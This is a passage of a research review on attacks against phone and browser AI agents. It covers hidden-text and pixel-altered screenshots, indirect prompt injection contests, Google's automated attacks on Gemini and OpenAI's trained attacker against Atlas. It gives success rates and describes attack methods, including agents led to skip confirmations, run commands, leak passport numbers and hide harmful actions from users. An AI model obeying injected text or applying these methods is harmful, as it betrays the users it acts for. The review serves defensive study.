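Zhang, Xie and colleagues demonstrated one complete attack. After a user asked AppAgent to send a message, hidden text made the agent wait before taking its next screenshot, which gave the malicious app more time to alter the screenshot file. The altered screenshot led the agent to type text that the user's computer ran as a command. This shows that an agent can obey hidden text, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

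The researchers also hid pictures in colour differences that people barely perceive. The tested models identified one image as WeChat's icon, though it looked plain white to a person. The researchers suggest that an attacker could send such an image through a messaging app, so the attack would not need a malicious app on the phone. But messaging services often compress photos, and common image formats discard fine colour detail first, so the hidden content might not survive.

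This is the closest any of these studies comes to an imperceptible image attack on a closed model through a phone agent. The attack is still semantic, because a person could recognise the hidden picture after adjusting the colours. The attacker only needs to know that the model can see the picture.

*When Agents See Differently* (2026) describes an attack that puts text optimised to influence an agent in places users overlook, such as descriptions in the phone's accessibility data and controls too small to tap. In *Effective and Stealthy One-Shot Jailbreaks on Deployed Mobile Vision–Language Agents* (2025), an app shows a malicious instruction for 30 seconds, and only when an agent is using the app. The instruction is plainly visible, so the attack depends on the user not looking at the screen.

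Several of these weaknesses have simple fixes. One of the five agents already receives screenshots directly instead of saving them where other apps can change them, and the others could do the same. Zhang, Xie and colleagues suggest increasing a screenshot's contrast to expose or wash out faint text, but they expect this to give only partial protection. Agents could also ignore the screen's hidden corners.

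If the model decides when to ask the user to confirm a risky action, hidden text can cause it to treat a dangerous action as routine and skip the confirmation. The researchers therefore recommend basing confirmation on what the action does, such as sending money or deleting data, regardless of how the model interprets the screen.

### Assistants already on phones

Most of the agents in these studies are research software. Zhang, Xie and colleagues note that the assistants phone makers build into their devices have different privileges and need separate analysis. Such an assistant may not use the debugging link, in which case an attack on that link would not affect it.

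*From Assistants to Adversaries* (2025) examined nine widely deployed agents, including phone manufacturers' assistants, such as YOYO Assistant, and general-purpose agents from other companies, such as Zhipu AI's AutoGLM. The researchers identified 11 places where an attacker could interfere with an agent's use of language, the screen or system functions, and built a semi-automated tool to test them.

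Every agent tested was vulnerable to at least one of the 11 types of attack, and the worst were vulnerable to eight. Phone makers' assistants can therefore have security flaws too. These counts don't measure how often attacks succeed. An agent with one flaw that any stranger can exploit may be at greater risk than one with eight flaws that all require a malicious app. The tests date from May 2025, and companies may have fixed some of the flaws since.

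### The missing test of altered images

Researchers have tested each part of a black-box pixel attack on a mobile agent, but not the whole attack. MissClick altered phone screens but needed the model's weights. Yang and colleagues attacked a GPT-4o agent, but only through the open OCR models it used. O-Attack fooled closed models with images that were not on a phone screen. The distracting icons misled Claude but were visible to anyone looking at the screen.

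AgentHazard places content in real apps and records what the agent does. It could fill part of this gap if it could also modify images inside an app, but Liu, Ye and colleagues list its inability to do so as a limitation. *MIRAGE* can edit captions inside pictures, but its attacks consist of visible text.

A direct test could use the seller of phone cases. The researchers would upload a product photo to a test copy of a shopping app, so that it went through the app's normal compression and resizing. A phone agent running on a closed model would then shop for a case many times, with different requests and competing products. The researchers would count how often it bought the seller's case with each of four versions of the photo:

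- the original photo
- a photo altered using surrogate models
- a photo containing very faint text
- a photo with the same text in plain view

They would also ask people holding a phone whether they noticed anything unusual.

If the faint text led to as many case sales as the computed pixels and users noticed it no more often, a seller would have little reason to compute pixel changes. Surrogate models would give the seller an advantage if compression erased the text but left the computed change intact, or if the agent read the text and ignored it.

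## Commercial agents: organised tests and recorded attacks

Nobody has yet run that test, but contest participants have made about two million attempts to mislead commercial models with text. Security researchers have also searched records of real attacks for signs of gradient-based methods.

### Contests and developers' own tests

The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to make AI agents misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, whose sponsors included the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed another from late 2025.

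Developers also attack their own models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's automated attacks on Gemini. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to attack the agent in its Atlas browser.

All four tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts an instruction into something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page.

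| Test | What the attacker could see | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | The agent's replies | About 1.8 million, on 22 models | 27.1% of sessions with indirect attacks |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | The conversation so far, the exact action to aim for and the agent's replies | 271,588, on 13 models | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
| Google DeepMind | The model's replies and, for some attacks, its output probabilities | 540 to 125,188 queries to build one attack text | On Gemini 2.5, the best texts worked in 0% to 94.6% of new conversations |
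| OpenAI | The agent's actions and its private reasoning | Not published | Not published |

The attacks were written text, and none of the four accounts reports a test of computed changes to an image's pixels. The success rates therefore apply to readable attacks and are a baseline for judging pixel attacks.

### Reading a contest's success rate

In the spring 2025 contest, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They made 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The published overall rate is 12.7%, apparently because it divides the successes by user sessions, which could contain several attempts. Indirect attacks succeeded much more often (27.1%) than requests typed straight into the chat (5.7%).

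In the contest's best-known result, most agents broke nearly all the rules tested within 10 to 100 queries. This result comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers selected 4,700 attacks that had already worked and replayed them on 19 models. A single attack per scenario broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attacks raised the rate to close to 100% for most models. An attacker who didn't already have a stock of proven attacks would need more attempts.

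The late 2025 contest was harder because, in most scenarios, participants had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and then reveal nothing about it in its final reply to the user. The 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times, in 3.2% of attempts. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%).

Eight of the 41 scenarios involved agents that worked from screenshots, and the attacker's text appeared in places such as sidebars and advertisements. Overall, 3.13% of attacks in these scenarios succeeded, but the rate was 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1% for Claude Opus 4.5.

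These rates may not show how many attempts an attacker would need. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 in each of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the main results. If every attempt had had an independent 0.5% chance of success, participants would have broken about 30 of the scenarios, but they broke 13. Attempts were not evenly spread, because participants chose which scenarios to attack, but the gap suggests that some scenarios were much harder than others. An attacker with a particular goal might therefore fail however often they try.

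When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the same models, those on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. The 0.5% therefore measures how hard it is to find a working attack, not how often that attack succeeds once found.

Attacks that worked on robust models often worked on weaker ones too. The researchers replayed 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, and these succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks found on Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Participants sometimes adapted a successful attack from one model to another, which may exaggerate how well attacks transfer. Still, the pattern favours attackers who write text without using gradients, because they can practise on the most robust commercial model they can query, while gradient-based attackers need a model with available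 weights.

The contest conditions also favoured attackers because participants knew the exact action they had to cause, and the organisers asked providers to turn off the filters that normally surround some of the models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn with the agent.

Later contests may show how much those surrounding safeguards help. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI company Reflection, Gray Swan repeated its contest several times up to August 2026. The report also describes a three-week public bug bounty for prompt injection against production agent harnesses, the software that connects models to tools in real products.

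### Google's attacks on Gemini

In Google DeepMind's tests, a simulated user asked Gemini to summarise an email or calendar entry. It contained text the attacker had written to make Gemini pass on private information from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number. Each text had to work in conversations the attacker had never seen.

The researchers used three main methods to find such texts. TAP rewrites readable instructions and uses only the model's replies to judge them. Actor-Critic also rewrites readable instructions, but uses the probability that the model will make the attacker's function call. Beam Search uses the same probability to choose random tokens, which it adds to the end of an instruction. These are the results for passport numbers:

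| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

TAP needed 2,160 to 4,320 queries to find each text in the table. A highly successful text against Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to make.

Google had trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of such attacks, including some that used email but none that used the calendar. Attack texts written for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and only 18% on Gemini 2.5. But when TAP could query Gemini 2.5, it found a calendar attack that worked 94.6% of the time, so testing only the older texts would have exaggerated the benefit of the training.

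These tests used the model without the safeguards in Google's products. A warning placed after the untrusted text in the prompt, telling Gemini not to reveal private information, cut the 94.6% to 6.2%. Shi and colleagues caution that such a warning could interfere when a user wants to share private information.

Google has Gemini's weights, so its researchers could have used gradients throughout. They considered GCG, a gradient-based method for text, but dropped it because early tests showed that Beam Search was more efficient at finding texts that worked across prompts. Even an attacker with full access may therefore prefer gradient-free methods for text attacks, though this may not be true for images.

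### OpenAI's trained attacker

OpenAI's attacker learns from its successes and failures. Before choosing a final attack, it can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent and returns a record of the agent's actions and reasoning. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again. OpenAI does not show the agent's reasoning to users, so its attacker gets better feedback than an outsider would.

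In one example, the attacker wrote an email telling the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks found this way and released it to all Atlas users.

OpenAI published no success rates or numbers of attempts, so outsiders cannot tell how much the training helped. The company lists white-box access to its own models as one of its advantages over attackers, but the method it describes learns from the agent's behaviour and does not need gradients through the agent's model. OpenAI or other developers may have tested computed images privately.

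### Altered images and commercial services

Outside researchers have tested altered images on commercial image-classification services. Earlier studies had reported that black-box attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds that these attacks are less effective against commercial cloud services, and attributes the difference to common mistakes that exaggerated their efficiency.

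An attacker may not need an optimised image. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) found in *Old Tricks, New Models* that simple, unoptimised changes could make three commercial moderation services accept images they had previously flagged as unsafe.

O-Attack's computed images also misled commercial models about unsafe content, and their changes were much harder for people to notice. Computing an image is therefore worth the extra effort mainly when the attacker has to hide the change from people, as in a seller's product photo that shoppers and the shop's staff will also see.

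### The evidence that real attackers don't compute gradients

The saying "real attackers don't compute gradients" comes from the title of a 2022 position paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, who work in universities and industry. They argued that companies have not made defences against adversarial examples a priority because attackers mostly use simple tactics.

The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a cybersecurity company that uses a deep-learning system to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the system returned uncertain results for about 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. Most of the phishing pages among them were unlike anything in the system's training data. In a small subset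 of the rest, the researchers found tricks that attackers had known for decades.

They also examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit, while the third-placed team was the first. The number of queries therefore left out much of the effort, namely the time people spent thinking.

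A case study of Facebook's spam detection suggests another reason attackers might avoid gradients. The system has several layers, and the early ones are designed to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. Few events reach the layer where deep learning is most useful. An attacker who fools one model still has to get past the other layers. The system also does not respond immediately, so the attacker gets little feedback.

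This evidence supports the claim that simple attacks are common more strongly than the claim that gradient attacks are absent. The phishing samples were pages that the detector was unsure about, so they would not include a page that a gradient attack had made the detector confidently classify as safe. In their slides, the researchers ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

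Investigators who found a suspicious image might not be able to tell how the attacker had made it. Nasr and colleagues, who studied Gmail's file classifier, suggest that an attacker could follow much the same procedure as their gradient attack but choose candidate changes at random. So even if attackers don't compute gradients, some of them may still optimise their attacks.

The claim also comes from work on systems that are harder to study than a consumer agent. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) consider white-box access to network intrusion detectors highly unrealistic because outsiders cannot see or query them. But anyone with an account can run a consumer agent and watch what it does, and some agents use models with downloadable weights.

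### What practitioners say about access

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who worked with AI whether outsiders could access their systems' training data, models, inputs or outputs. They compared the answers to this anonymous questionnaire with what six types of attack require.

Systems generally either let people query the model and see its outputs or gave no access. Each of the six types of attack, including adversarial examples, was possible in some of the systems. But Grosse and colleagues concluded that research often assumes attackers have too much access. In particular, many black-box attacks assume more queries than real systems would allow, though some need only a few.

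The survey is a better guide to companies' internal models than to today's agents. The researchers recruited participants through social media, professional groups and personal contacts, but did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with services such as ChatGPT. Many developers now build agents on such services. The survey also measured whether attacks were possible, so it cannot show how often anyone attempted them.

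### What the lack of recorded attacks can show

No public report appears to confirm that anyone has used a gradient-computed image maliciously against an AI agent. The known attacks on commercial agents mostly come from researchers and curious users, and they use text or ordinary web features. Fortune (2025) reported several early demonstrations against Atlas, including one that hid "copy to clipboard" actions behind a page's buttons. Dziemian and colleagues cite the security researcher Johann Rehberger's attacks on Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT's Operator agent and the programming agent Devin.

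One explanation for the lack of recorded pixel attacks is that attackers don't need them, because readable text takes less effort and already works on closed models. People are also less likely to notice and report a pixel attack. If an agent buys the wrong phone case, the user may assume it made an ordinary mistake. Readable attacks can go unnoticed too, as the late 2025 contest showed, but they leave words on a page or in a log that investigators can search for. An altered photo looks normal, so nobody will examine its pixels without a reason to suspect it.

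A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that people recognise and report a fraction d of successful attacks, and that each report is independent. The chance that n attacks produce no reports at all is

(1 − d)ⁿ

If people report half of all attacks, the chance that five attacks all go unreported is only 3%. If they report 1%, it takes 299 attacks for the chance of no reports to fall below 5%. Nobody knows what fraction of attacks using altered images is reported. The lack of reports is good evidence against widespread attacks that victims would recognise, but it is compatible with hundreds of attacks that hardly any victims would recognise.

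The attacker has to publish the altered image, which leaves some evidence. If the agent's provider keeps screenshots, it could replay a disputed purchase with the original photo and with a slightly blurred copy. If the agent's choice consistently changes, that would be a reason to investigate further, though blurring would not expose every attack and could also change some choices when there was no attack.

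The number of attacks also affects whether a defence is worth its cost. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, start with a simple case. Every error costs the same, every attack works on the ordinary model and none works on the defended one. Ignoring the cost of training, the defence is worthwhile if

A · p > z

Here A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is the share of inputs that are attacks and z is the accuracy lost to the defence. If the ordinary model is right 95% of the time and 1% of inputs are attacks, z can be up to 0.95 percentage points.

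A successful attack on an agent may do far more damage than an ordinary error. In the WebMirage tests, JPEG compression lowered the attack's success rate by 16.7 percentage points, but it also made the agent fail 10.7% of the tasks it could otherwise complete. If one hijacked task does as much damage as 100 ordinary failures, compression is worthwhile only if more than about one task in 160 contains an attack image. No recorded evidence suggests that attacks are nearly that common, but a defence that caused fewer failures would be worthwhile at a much lower rate.

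### Whether attackers would switch to pixels

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the method that achieves their goal with the fewest resources. Pixel attacks could therefore become more attractive if readable instructions stopped working.

Newer models resist known attacks better. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. However, contest participants had written some of those attacks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest. Google's own tests showed how much success an attacker can regain by querying the new model.

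Those tests are also the closest thing to evidence on whether attackers would switch methods. After Google trained Gemini against injected instructions, attacks that added random tokens almost stopped working, while readable instructions still succeeded between 40.8% and 94.6% of the time. An attacker would have had no reason to switch to random tokens. But the training examples included the output of all three attack methods. The attacks were also all text, and this kind of training might do nothing against an altered photo that contains no instruction.

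A filter that looks for instructions in text does little against altered images, as the WebMirage tests showed, so it can make pixel attacks more attractive. Other defences limit what the agent can do, whatever has influenced it. For example, if the agent must show the user the product and price before it pays, the user can see that the "red" phone case is black. This makes both text and pixel attacks less profitable, so attackers have less reason to switch methods.

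Some attackers may prefer to alter an image's pixels even if readable text works more often. A shop can search its listings for instructions to AI agents and ban the sellers responsible. A seller with an altered photo, however, might stay on the site for months and could earn more in total despite a lower success rate.

Gray Swan's contests could test whether attackers would switch from text to images as text became harder to use. In the late 2025 contest, participants placed text in advertisements on web pages that agents viewed through screenshots. If later contests also let them upload an image for the same space, the organisers could compare the two methods on the same closed models and track which one participants chose over time.
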